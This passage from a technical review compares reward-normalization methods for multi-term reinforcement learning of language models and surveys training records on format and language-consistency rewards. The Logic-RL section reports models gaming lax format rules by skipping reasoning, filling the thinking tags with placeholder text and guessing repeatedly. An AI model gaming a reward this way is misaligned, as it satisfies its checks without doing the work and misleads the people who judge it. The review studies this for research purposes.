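Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. The different scales of the rewards may explain it better, although this is an interpretation that the experiment did not establish. Suppose that all four calls in a group are equally correct and only one is well formatted. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of 1.73. In another group, where format is constant and half of the calls are perfect while the rest score −3, each perfect call gets an advantage of 1. Without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, the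 two advantages are 0.75 and 3, which makes format about seven times weaker relative to correctness. The division usually gives small terms too much influence, but here it may have kept the format term from being outweighed by a correctness term with six times its range.

Scale alone would make format slow to improve but would not push it from 4.7% to zero, so something else must also have made well-formatted responses less likely. The final model still had an accuracy of 29.3%, so a call can be correct without the required format. If correct calls were much more often badly formatted than well formatted, reinforcing correctness would have made badly formatted calls more likely at the expense of well-formatted ones.

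Instability could also explain the failed runs. They lacked GDPO's final division across the batch, and when Liu and colleagues removed this step from GDPO, some of its runs also failed to converge. A direct test would be to rescale the correctness reward to between 0 and 1 and repeat the failed runs, still without the division. If the models then learned the format, the main cause would be the reward's scale.

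GDPO's weights can work as a designer would expect when neither reward reaches its maximum. *Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi et al., 2026) used GDPO to train models that turn digital sheet music into short programs. One reward measured how accurately the program reproduced the notes, and the other measured how readable its code was. During reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter model's note accuracy on synthetic music rose from 0.46 to 0.73, and its readability rose from 0.58 to 0.74. Raising the readability weight made the code more readable and less accurate. The length reward in the mathematics experiments responded far less to its weight, perhaps because a model could satisfy it almost completely. *Decomposer* does not compare GDPO with GRPO, so the gains are not evidence that separate normalization was necessary.

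### Discounting a term as it saturates

Separate normalization gives a nearly saturated term its full weight whenever its scores still differ. SA-MRPO, which Wang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, tries to correct this by asking how much of a term's possible reward the model already earns. It computes a saturation ratio for each term from the whole batch:

s = (mean score − minimum score) / (maximum score − minimum score)

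It then multiplies the term's nominal weight w by a discount:

discounted weight = w · (1 − s)^γ

The exponent γ sets the strength of the discount. At γ = 0 there is no discount, and the method is identical to GDPO. Otherwise, the algorithm normalizes each term within its group, multiplies it by the discounted weight, adds the terms, and divides the sum by the standard deviation of the batch.

In the example grader, the weights begin at 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for format, a ratio of 4:1. With γ = 1 and the starting success rates of 2% and 40%, the ratio becomes 6.5:1. Once format reaches 99% and correctness 20%, it is 320:1. So the discount is mild at the start, when an easy term improves fastest, and becomes severe only after most of that improvement has happened.

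How large should γ be? For a pass-or-fail term with success rate p, in large groups and with prompts of equal difficulty, combining the discount with the separate normalization gives an effective weight of

w · (1 − p)^(γ − 1/2) / √p

As p approaches 1, this weight grows without limit if γ is below 0.5, approaches the nominal weight if γ is exactly 0.5, and shrinks to zero if γ is above 0.5. A small γ therefore only reduces the problem SA-MRPO is meant to solve. In a sweep on a 3B model, Wang and colleagues found the highest average accuracy at γ = 0.5, but every setting from 0.25 to 1 came within about half a percentage point of it.

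The discount can also reverse the sign of a rollout's advantage. Take a rollout that does well on one term and badly on another, and suppose that the more saturated term initially decides the sign. Let a be the size of that term's weighted contribution and c the size of the other one, with a greater than c. Wang and colleagues prove that the sign changes exactly once as γ increases, at

γ* = ln(a/c) / ln(b₂/b₁)

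where b₁ is 1 − s for the more saturated term and b₂ is 1 − s for the other.

The earlier example of an untidy correct answer shows why this is useful. With weights of 0.55 for correctness and 0.45 for format, the answer gained 0.55 for being correct and lost 1.19 for being the only untidy one among eight, so training made it less likely. If 95% of the batch is well formatted and 50% is correct, training reinforces the answer when γ is above the threshold γ* = 0.34. This concerns only one rollout's advantage, and the overall update may still point in much the same direction.

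The method does not prevent a mastered term from getting worse. If the term's score falls, its weight rises again, but only after some of the behavior has been lost. The formula also does not distinguish a term that the model has yet to learn from one that it can never fully satisfy. A reward whose practical ceiling is 0.6 always has at least 40% of its possible range unachieved, so its weight stays high.

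### Twelve wins out of fifteen

Wang and colleagues compared SA-MRPO with GDPO on mathematics in three configurations: a 7B model with rewards for correctness, length and format, and a 3B model with and without the format reward. They tested each configuration on five benchmarks, and SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of the 15 comparisons. On AIME 2024, the 7B model scored 16.5% with SA-MRPO and 11.5% with GDPO.

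These 15 successes are not independent, because Wang and colleagues trained each configuration only once per method. The results come from three pairs of runs, and a lucky run could have helped on all five benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, SA-MRPO's gains in the three pairs are 1.8, 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points, but without repeated runs it is hard to know how much of this is chance. SA-MRPO exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of the 15 comparisons, though never in more than 1.7% of responses. In a single comparison on programming, it passed more tests than GDPO on three of four benchmarks.

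The difference was larger when Wang and colleagues trained the 7B DeepSeek reasoning model with the same kinds of reward for correctness and length. As in the runs above, the length reward declined from the first token onward. Over five benchmarks, SA-MRPO averaged 26.6% accuracy with responses of 459 tokens, and GDPO averaged 22.8% with 333 tokens. On AIME, however, SA-MRPO scored 7.3% and GDPO 5.2%, while the untrained model had scored 55.4% in Liu and colleagues' evaluation, which allowed much longer responses. The discount slowed the loss of accuracy but did not come close to preventing it, because a reward that increases with every token saved conflicts with long reasoning however it is normalized.

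### Favoring the terms that vary most

DVAO assumes almost the opposite of what GDPO does. Jiang and colleagues argue that terms with a large within-group spread carry a stronger learning signal and that terms with little spread are mostly noise. Their method therefore favors terms with more spread, which, as the algebra showed, amounts to the ordinary weighted sum with a larger denominator.

Qwen3 base models were trained on mathematics with equal reward weights for correctness and for staying within a length limit. The limit was easy to meet, since more than 90% of the models' responses were within it before this training. The table gives average accuracy and the share of responses within the limit.

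| Training | 4B: accuracy | 4B: within limit | 8B: accuracy | 8B: within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 39.9% | 77.8% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| Sum-then-normalize | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| Normalize-then-sum | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

The correctness-only runs provide a baseline for measuring how much the length reward hurt accuracy. On the 8B model, adding the length reward lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points under every method except GDPO, where accuracy fell by 38 points. On the 4B model, accuracy fell by about one point under the two standard methods, while DVAO finished with higher accuracy than the correctness-only run.

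GDPO's collapse is weaker evidence against separate normalization than it seems, because the method in the row above it also normalizes each term separately and does not collapse. By Jiang and colleagues' description, GDPO differs only in the final division across the batch, which cannot change the balance between correctness and length in that update but can change the size of the step. Wang and colleagues show that, with a single reward, this division multiplies GRPO's advantages by √(B/M), where B is the number of groups in the batch and M is the number whose scores vary, so the advantages double when only a quarter of the groups vary. Larger steps late in training might have destabilized the runs, although the usual optimizers offset much of such a change. A bug in the implementation could also have destabilized them.

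On tool calls, the batch division seemed to help. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correctness and format, and GDPO reached 60.1% accuracy, compared with 44.3% for normalize-then-sum without the batch division. DVAO reached 63.0% and sum-then-normalize 58.4%. Since the division lowered scores by 25 or more points on one task and raised them by 16 on another, the differences are more likely to reflect unstable runs than a consistent effect of the division. Liu and colleagues' observation that GDPO sometimes fails without the batch division also suggests instability.

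The tool-calling runs also show a term that looks easy helping the model learn the hard one. With a reward for correctness only, Qwen2.5-3B barely improved, from 36.1% to 36.6%. With a format reward added, it reached between 51.0% and 56.7%, depending on the method. However, format was not easy for the 3B model before training, when it got the format right only 5.7% of the time.

DVAO gives a reward more weight when its spread is large, but a large spread can come from noise as well as from real differences. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B by setting the length reward to zero for a fixed, arbitrary share of responses. In clean runs, the model's correctness score rose by 10 to 12 points. Corrupting 10% of the length rewards changed little, but corrupting 30% lowered correctness by 10.2 points under DVAO, 5.9 under GDPO and 2.1 under SA-MRPO with γ = 0.75. DVAO lost almost all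 its gain from training because the false zeros increased the spread of the length reward, and therefore its weight. Each figure comes from one run, but this mechanism is what DVAO's formula would predict.

### Changing only the denominator

Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO, with its correlation-based denominator, on code generation with seven reward terms. The weights were 0.60 for passing all the tests, 0.25 for running without errors, and 0.05 each for format, valid syntax and successful compilation. The rest of the reward was 0.30 for structural similarity to a reference program and up to 0.20 for speed, which counted only if the program passed every test. The table gives the average share of problems solved over four benchmarks.

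| Model | No training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO came first at every size. GRPO and GDPO were nearly tied on the three smaller models, so normalizing the terms separately made little difference there. On the 228 test problems from the training dataset, CorrGRPO led GRPO by two problems for the 0.5B model and by 19 for the 7B model.

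The 7B results look very much like an easy term absorbing the training signal. Under GRPO, the share of programs that ran without errors rose from 80.7% to 85.5%, while the share that passed every test rose only from 14.9% to 15.8%. Under CorrGRPO, the share that ran without errors stayed at 80.7%, and the share that passed every test rose to 24.1%.

But because CorrGRPO does not change the balance between terms within a group, its gain must come from changing how much each group counts or how large the updates are. Both are plausible. CorrGRPO reduces the influence of groups in which only a small term varies, as leaving out the division would. Its advantages were also 2.5 to 10 times smaller than GRPO's in the three example groups, which would weaken the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Smaller updates could also explain why, as Hu and colleagues observed,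 the model's outputs stayed more varied under CorrGRPO. A comparison with Dr. GRPO would help to separate the two explanations, but Hu and colleagues' coding table does not include one.

In additional runs with DAPO, which here discarded groups whose accuracy reward did not vary and so gave no correctness signal, the 7B model averaged 50.7%. Adding CorrGRPO's denominator raised this only to 50.9%. These results fit the idea that such groups caused GRPO's poor result, but DAPO also changes other parts of the algorithm. CISPO, which changes how the algorithm limits each update, reached 50.3% even with GRPO's advantages.

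Adding CorrGRPO's denominator to GDPO lowered the average from 48.9% to 48.2%. In that combination, the denominator only scales all the advantages in a batch by a common factor. A difference of 0.7 points can therefore arise with no change in the balance between terms, so a new method's gain of a point or two may not come from a better balance.

Hu and colleagues also used CorrGRPO to train a model on two equally weighted terms: running without errors and passing all the tests. Running without errors, the easier term, levelled off at 92% to 96% after about 100 steps, while passing all the tests kept rising, from about 36% to 54%.

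On tool calling, CorrGRPO produced more fully correct calls than GRPO for all three models on the training dataset's own test set, but only by one to three examples. The gains on a separate benchmark, API-Bank, were 1.1 to 3.9 points.

Their last experiment trained agents to complete a user's task while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B resisted 89% of the attacks but completed only 31% of the tasks under attack, so security was the easier goal, judged by initial success rates. GRPO raised task completion under attack to 80% and CorrGRPO raised it to 83%, so the easier goal did not stop the harder one from improving under either method. On a different benchmark, without further training, the GRPO model completed only 30% of ordinary tasks, down from 65%, while the CorrGRPO model completed 60%.

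### Conflicting advice about small differences

The methods give a designer four incompatible pieces of advice:

| Advice | Method | A term whose scores differ only slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Equalize the spreads | MO-GRPO, GDPO | Enlarge its differences |
| Favor terms with more spread | DVAO | Keep its differences small |
| Discount saturated terms | SA-MRPO | Enlarge its differences, less so as the average score nears the maximum |
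| Keep the weighted sum | CorrGRPO | Keep its share within the group and rescale the whole group |

How to normalize a term with a small spread depends on why the spread is small. If the grader happens to use small numbers, equalizing the spreads corrects for the difference in scale. If the scores differ only through grader noise, enlarging the differences does harm by amplifying that noise. If nearly every response already earns the maximum, putting more pressure on the term can achieve little. If the designer chose a small weight on purpose, the differences should stay small. The standard deviation can be the same in all four cases, so no formula that uses it alone can treat them all correctly.

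Wang and colleagues come closest to a comparison on equal terms. They trained the 7B DeepSeek model with several methods in the same codebase, usually two or three times each. The length reward was full up to 1,024 tokens and fell to zero at 2,048. SAW, one of these methods, gives more weight to terms whose spread is large relative to their mean. The first two columns show rewards on problems like those in training, and the last shows average accuracy on four benchmarks.

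| Method | Correctness reward | Length reward | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.296 | 0.973 | 33.2% |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 | 42.6% |
| DVAO | 0.452 | 0.996 | 40.0% |
| SAW | 0.510 | 0.927 | 47.4% |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 | 49.9% |

GRPO's last place is weak evidence against it, because its reward included an additional format reward and a drift penalty that the other methods' rewards did not. GDPO and DVAO are practically tied. GDPO's lead on the benchmarks comes entirely from AIME, where it scored 22.2% to DVAO's 11.1%, a difference of about three problems. On the other three benchmarks, DVAO's average is 0.4 points higher. This near tie contradicts Jiang and colleagues, who found DVAO far ahead of GDPO on mathematics. SA-MRPO's margin over SAW is about as large as the variation between runs.

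SA-MRPO's lead over GDPO is larger, at about seven points, but its length reward is lower. SA-MRPO reduces the weight of the length term during training, so its lead may only reflect a different tradeoff between correctness and length compliance, which GDPO might also have reached with a smaller length weight. Ruling this out requires varying the weights for every method and comparing correctness at each level of length compliance.

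Jiang and colleagues did vary the weights, giving correctness a share of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and plotted the resulting trade-offs for a mathematics model and a tool-calling model. DVAO achieved the best trade-offs for both models. But GDPO's results varied erratically as the weights changed, and it had collapsed at equal weights, so its part of the comparison is hard to trust. The comparison did not include SA-MRPO or CorrGRPO.

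No experiment has yet shown which of the four kinds of advice is best. Each new method does best in the paper that introduces it, and the ranking of the older methods changes from paper to paper. For example, both teams that tested GDPO on tool calls, with two models each, found it about two points more accurate than sum-then-normalize. The difference ranged from −0.2 to +1.6 points on Hu and colleagues' programming tasks, and GDPO was 26 and 32 points less accurate on Jiang and colleagues' mathematics problems.

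A more decisive test would put every reward on the same scale, tune the weights with equal effort for each method and repeat each run several times. It should also include a baseline that none of these comparisons used, the plain weighted sum divided only by the batch's standard deviation. That method preserves the nominal weights across groups and adds no new formula.

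## Training records: format rewards in reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models have published many accounts of training with format rewards. Most cover a single run, often much longer than the experiments above. These records can show when format compliance levelled off and how accuracy changed afterwards, but they rarely show whether the format reward helped or hurt, because few developers also trained a model without it.

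### The reward behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of its R1 model, by reinforcement learning alone, without supervised examples first. The introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* describes the model's reward as based solely on the correctness of final answers, but the section on reward design says the reward is the sum of an accuracy term and a format term, combined "with the same weight". If both terms score 0 or 1, a wrong answer with the required thinking tags earns as much as a correct answer without them.

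DeepSeek's training run lasted 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose fivefold, from 15.6% to 77.9%, so the equally weighted format reward did not stop the model from improving on the harder accuracy reward. The main training curves for this run plot accuracy and response length, so they do not show when the format reward levelled off.

### Curves that separate format from accuracy

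Other developers have plotted each reward term separately. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model from the open-weight Qwen family that simulates the environments in which AI agents act. Its reward was the mean of scores for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. Over 440 training steps, format and quality made 90% of their total improvement within the first 90 steps, while consistency and realism took about 250 steps.

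The five scores had equal weight, so the weights cannot explain this order. However, a score may reach 90% of its total improvement early because it improves very little, rather than because it is easy to improve. Quality finished early but also improved the least, by 0.11 points, while consistency improved the most, from 2.81 to 3.10. Factuality remained the lowest score throughout.

In *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026), where a model writes optimization problems as code and a solver runs them, the format rewards also saturated early while correctness kept rising. In *Segmentation before Answering* (2026), a model that reasons about images had already learned the required tags from supervised training, so its format reward was high from the start of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy reward rose from about 0.35 to over 0.55.

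These curves are evidence of the order in which the format and accuracy terms rose, and evidence against a lasting takeover by format. They are not evidence that learning the format helped accuracy rise later, although *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* interprets its own curves that way. The terms can rise in this order without influencing each other, as in the one-logit model, and a single run cannot rule out that accuracy would have risen sooner without the format term.

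Curves of the total reward are even less informative. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, one run rewarded partial word overlap with the right answer and gave well-formed answers at least 0.1. It reached the highest training reward of three runs, 0.358, but had the lowest peak exact-match rate, 20.5%. The run with the overlap reward alone peaked at a reward of 0.314 and an exact-match rate of 21.9%. The difference in exact matches is too small to show that the minimum did harm, but ranking the runs by reward would have been a mistake.

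### Learning the format without a format reward

Format compliance can rise without a format reward. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The checker read answers only from inside prescribed tags, and the prompt explained those tags and supplied the opening thinking tag. The models often used the format from the start, and early in training they came to use it almost every time.

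The 32B model trained for 1,100 steps on the full dataset and another 100 on difficult problems. It scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 and 92.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. DeepSeek's own model from the same base scored 47.0% and 91.6% after about ten times as many steps. A model can therefore reach this level without a format reward, but the comparison does not isolate the reward's effect because the two projects also differed in data and algorithm.

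*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) offers an explanation for the early rise. When a response earns a reward only if it is both well formatted and correct, the paper argues, early updates mostly improve format if the model is weaker at format than at the substance of the task. The one-logit model agrees. Let p_f be the rate of correct format and p_s the rate of right answers, and suppose that the two are independent. The expected reward is p_f × p_s, and the contributions of format and substance to its initial growth stand in the ratio

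(1 − p_f)² : (1 − p_s)²

Under a correctness-only reward, if the model uses the format 10% of the time and finds the right answer 30% of the time, format supplies 62% of the initial growth in reward, because the weaker skill contributes more. Under a weighted sum with equal weights and low base rates, the skill with the higher base rate improves faster. Format can therefore rise early for two different reasons, although the curves may look alike.

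### Three reasons why format and accuracy rise together

When measured accuracy rises along with format compliance, there are at least three possible reasons. The model may give the same answers as before but put them where the grader can read them. Training on format may bring out ability the model already has, for instance by getting it to work in steps and stop at an answer. Or the model may have become better at reasoning.

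Regrading the same responses with a more lenient reader separates the first explanation from the other two. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) did this for four pairs of 7B models, each a base model and its version after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The tests were three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. Across the comparisons where answer-reading programs from public code showed a clear gain, that gain averaged 22.5 percentage points. A single program that also accepted answers stated in ordinary text found a gain of only 4.0 points, so 82% of the apparent gain came from where the model wrote its answer. The figure was 77% when language models read the responses instead. Including every comparison with a nonzero apparent gain lowered the 82% to 75%.

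Three of the four trained models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that rewarded only correctness, so this shift toward boxed answers also happened without a format reward. The shift does not explain everything those models learned. On two mathematics benchmarks, both the base and trained models boxed nearly all the answers that Lyu's program could read, and the gain from format was close to zero. Lyu also found almost no gain from format in a 32B model trained with another recipe.

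Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, graded the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct model both strictly and leniently. A short GRPO run raised strict accuracy, which requires the right answer inside the trained tags, from 5.0% to 17.5%. Use of the tags rose from 9.2% to 53.3%, while lenient accuracy changed much less, so most of the early gain came from using the tags. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps, the answers themselves improved, and lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Strict accuracy also reached 40.8% as nearly every response came to use the tags.

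Sampling the base model many times can distinguish existing ability from new ability, which lenient grading cannot do. Du and colleagues took 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterward. The base model solved every problem at least once in 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its single attempts succeeded. On these problems, training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

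In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that solved 13 to 30 percentage points more competition problems than its base model, even when both had up to 128 attempts per problem. Poor readability is unlikely to explain a gap that persists over so many attempts, because a base model that wrote a readable answer only a third of the time would still have about 43 readable attempts out of 128. The gap is better evidence of improved reasoning than any curve of single-attempt accuracy, although even 128 attempts do not show everything a base model can do.

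Once format has saturated, more readable answers cannot explain further gains in accuracy. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, reward and response length rose abruptly around step 680, long after the models had adopted the format. The gain in *Segmentation before Answering* also came when format was already high. Neither record is enough to tell whether the gains came from ability the models already had or from better reasoning.

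### Rewarding format alone

A more direct test removes correctness from the reward. Any gain must then come from readability or existing ability, because the reward does not depend on whether an answer is right. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained six models with GRPO, either on correctness or on a format reward of 1 for a well-formed mathematical answer. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023, another competition. The last column divides the gain from the format reward by the gain from the correctness reward.

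| Model | No training | Correctness reward | Format reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama 3.1) | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 44% |

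For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the accuracy curves of the format-only and correctness runs were nearly identical for about 15 steps, by which time the model had made about 85% of its total improvement. After 100 steps, the format-only run had barely improved further. A reward for both format and moderate response length, which also didn't check answers, raised the model's accuracy to 56.8%, higher than in the correctness run.

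These gains are partly due to low starting scores. Xin and colleagues measured 1.0% on MATH500 for the untrained DeepSeek-Math-7B, whereas Zeng and colleagues measured 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 50.8% and 63.6%. Both groups tested the same untrained models, so differences in prompts and grading must account for much of the gap. Training on format probably recovered some of the accuracy lost to an unsuitable prompt.

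Two other experiments found large gains from format rewards alone. According to Lyu, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that rewarding any boxed expression recovered about half of the gain from the true reward on MATH500. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that a format reward improved results by about 29% on the same benchmark and 11% on average, less than a correctness reward did.

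Yet gains on this benchmark are not always due to the reward's content. *Spurious Rewards* also tried random rewards, which raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for the true reward. Random rewards carry no information, yet they did better than the format reward. *Checking the Checkers* summarizes the dispute over why. One explanation is that the algorithm's limit on update size may, as a side effect, amplify habits the model already has. Another is that the model had seen the test, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The random-reward gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

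*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) avoided contamination by using newly generated calculation problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on these when rewarded for correct answers. Random or wrong rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which the paper attributes to learning the format. The large shares in the table may therefore be specific to familiar benchmarks and to models with extensive mathematical training. But Xin and colleagues report gains on newer tests for their format-and-length reward, so contamination is unlikely to explain all of that reward's gains.

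### When a format rule does harm

Five projects trained models both with and without a format reward, so their results are more useful for judging whether the reward does harm. SimpleRL-Zoo is one of them. *FrameThinker* (2025) trained a model to examine long videos over several turns, and *TPRU* (2026) trained one to understand procedures in images. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mixed many prompt formats in one run. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) trained a model to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers.

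| Project and model | Format rule | Result compared with no format reward |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Llama-3.1-8B | −1 unless the answer is boxed | Accuracy did not improve and training collapsed |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-7B | The same | Lower accuracy and shorter reasoning late in training |
| *FrameThinker* | A bonus about as large as the accuracy reward | The model stopped taking actions and answered at once |
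| *TPRU*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | A format reward added to accuracy | Slightly better |
| *PrAg-PO*, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Up to 1 point for the right number of tags | Higher accuracy and a later collapse |
| Alam and Rastogi, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.1 for tags, 0.9 for the answer | Kept its written reasoning but rarely found the right sequence |

The SimpleRL-Zoo penalty scored a correct answer outside the box lower (−1) than a wrong answer inside it (0). When a model seldom uses the box, a group of eight responses might contain one that is boxed but wrong, one that is correct but unboxed, and six that are wrong and unboxed. GRPO then gives the boxed wrong answer an advantage of +2.65 and the correct answer −0.38. If the reward depended only on correctness, the correct answer would get the +2.65. A weak base model produces many such groups, which is a good reason to expect the failure that Zeng and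 colleagues saw with Llama. Without the penalty, Llama's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%.

Requiring a format does not always have this effect. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* also gave no reward for a correct answer outside the tags, but it gave none for a wrong answer inside them either, so training never reinforced well-formatted wrong answers over correct ones.

The late decline of Qwen2.5-7B is harder to explain, because it followed the rule from the start. Some responses may hit the length limit before reaching the boxed answer. The penalty would then fall mainly on long responses and teach the model to write less, which fits its shorter reasoning. This explanation does not fit Llama, whose responses grew longer under the same rule.

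*FrameThinker* failed because actions carried a risk. Suppose the model answers correctly 50% of the time when it takes actions and 30% when it guesses, and a malformed action forfeits the whole reward. With no format reward, taking actions is better than guessing if they go wrong less than 40% of the time. With a format bonus of 1, that limit drops to 13%, so an early model that makes frequent mistakes does better by guessing. The developers dropped the bonus and relied on the accuracy reward, which the model loses when a malformed action ends the attempt.

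Strict format rules have also accompanied large improvements. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M for 3,600 steps on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Correct format scored 1 and incorrect format −1. A right answer scored 2, a wrong one −1.5, and a missing or unreadable one −2. A correctly formatted response therefore earned 3 if its answer was right and −0.5 if it was wrong, while a malformed response earned −3 if its answer also counted as unreadable. In that case, fixing the format of a wrong answer added 2.5 points and correcting the answer added another 3.5, so format made up a substantial part of the reward.

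Xie and colleagues tightened their format rules because the early ones were easy to exploit. The model skipped the thinking section, moved its reasoning into the answer tags, repeated the question, or filled the thinking section with phrases such as "thinking process here". It also guessed repeatedly and returned to thinking after answering. The revised rules required every tag exactly once and in order, real reasoning between the thinking tags, and a conclusion that the checker could extract.

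Average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight people, more than any in the training data, it rose from 1% to 67%. More readable answers can hardly explain these gains, since the untrained model solved 49% of two-person puzzles and so must have written readable answers to at least that many. Xie and colleagues do not compare the final rules with a run that had no format reward, so the result shows only that strict rules need not prevent learning. These rules were probably easier to meet than the box requirement was for Llama, because Xie and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model and supplied the opening thinking tag. They had more trouble with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which kept writing Python code that broke the required format.

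Lu and colleagues used much looser rules. Their reward counted tags, gave partial credit for some of them and ignored their order, but the models learned the order anyway. This reward was enough to make one model follow 13 different prompt formats. When the researchers removed the format rewards, the model ignored the prompts' instructions, and training collapsed at about 1,500 steps instead of continuing past 2,000. This ablation supports using format rewards to keep responses varied. But because it removed the rules altogether, it doesn't show that loose rules work better than strict ones, and a tag counter would also reward the empty thinking sections that Xie and colleagues found.

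A format reward can keep a model writing out its reasoning without making that reasoning effective. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded a model only for the length of the subsequence, it stopped writing out its reasoning within a few updates. With the format bonus, responses stayed near their original length, although these runs also had a higher length limit. Under either reward, the model identified the actual subsequence less reliably than before training.

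Their other task, choosing the largest set of activities that do not overlap, shows that a side reward can have lasting effects. The standard solution starts by sorting the activities by finishing time. Alam and Rastogi first rewarded only the sorting, then switched to rewarding the answer. The model recovered after 10 updates on sorting, but after 30 it failed to improve even on the training problems. The untrained model got the order exactly right only 0.17% of the time, so sorting was not an easy term by base rate. Combining it with the answer and sequence rewards at equal weight did no comparable damage. The damage came from training on the side reward alone for too long, which is a reason to be careful with schedules that teach format first.

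## Training records: language-consistency rewards in reasoning models

Reasoning models sometimes switch languages while they work on a problem. A model asked a question in Hindi may reason partly in English before it answers in Hindi. Users who don't read English can't follow that reasoning, so some developers reward the model for keeping to one language. Several also trained models without this reward, which makes it possible to estimate how much the added term reduces performance.

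### Why models mix languages

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, tested a dozen models on logic puzzles in six languages and exam questions in 15. The models mixed languages most when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. They also mixed more on harder problems, and more in science and mathematics than in other subjects. The final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question. Training usually checks only the final answer, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a model can reason in whatever language leads to a correct one.

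DeepSeek suggests that its models mix languages because their base model learned mostly from Chinese and English text. An accuracy reward can strengthen this habit. If a model solves more problems when it reasons in English, its English attempts earn more reward, so training makes English more likely even for questions in other languages.

To counteract this, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 added a language-consistency term to the accuracy reward:

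language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

Like the format reward of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, this term also pays for wrong answers.

### DeepSeek's ablation

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) compares two training runs of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one with the language-consistency reward and one without. Over about 5,000 steps, language consistency gradually declined without the reward but stayed stable with it. Accuracy on AIME was comparable in the two runs, while the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, was slightly lower with the reward.

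In the published plots, language consistency stayed above roughly 0.85 even without the reward, while AIME accuracy ranged from about 45% to 63% and LiveCodeBench scores from about 38% to 50%. Language consistency was therefore an easy term from the start. DeepSeek accepted the small loss in programming performance because people prefer readable reasoning.

Group normalization could have made the damage worse, because it enlarges small differences in language when correctness does not vary. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, but four reason entirely in the target language and four use it for 95% of their words. The first four still get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. If such groups were common, they did no visible harm to performance in mathematics, which suggests that an easy term can take a large share of the training signal without damaging the hard one.

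The loss in programming was measured in a single pair of runs, so it could be partly chance. It could also come from the way the reward counts words. Program code contains many English words, so a simple counter might penalize a model for writing code while it reasons about a question asked in Chinese. DeepSeek did not test this explanation.

The reward also did not eliminate language mixing. Wang and colleagues still found it in the finished DeepSeek-R1, most of all on puzzles in French.

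### From a small bonus to a strict rule

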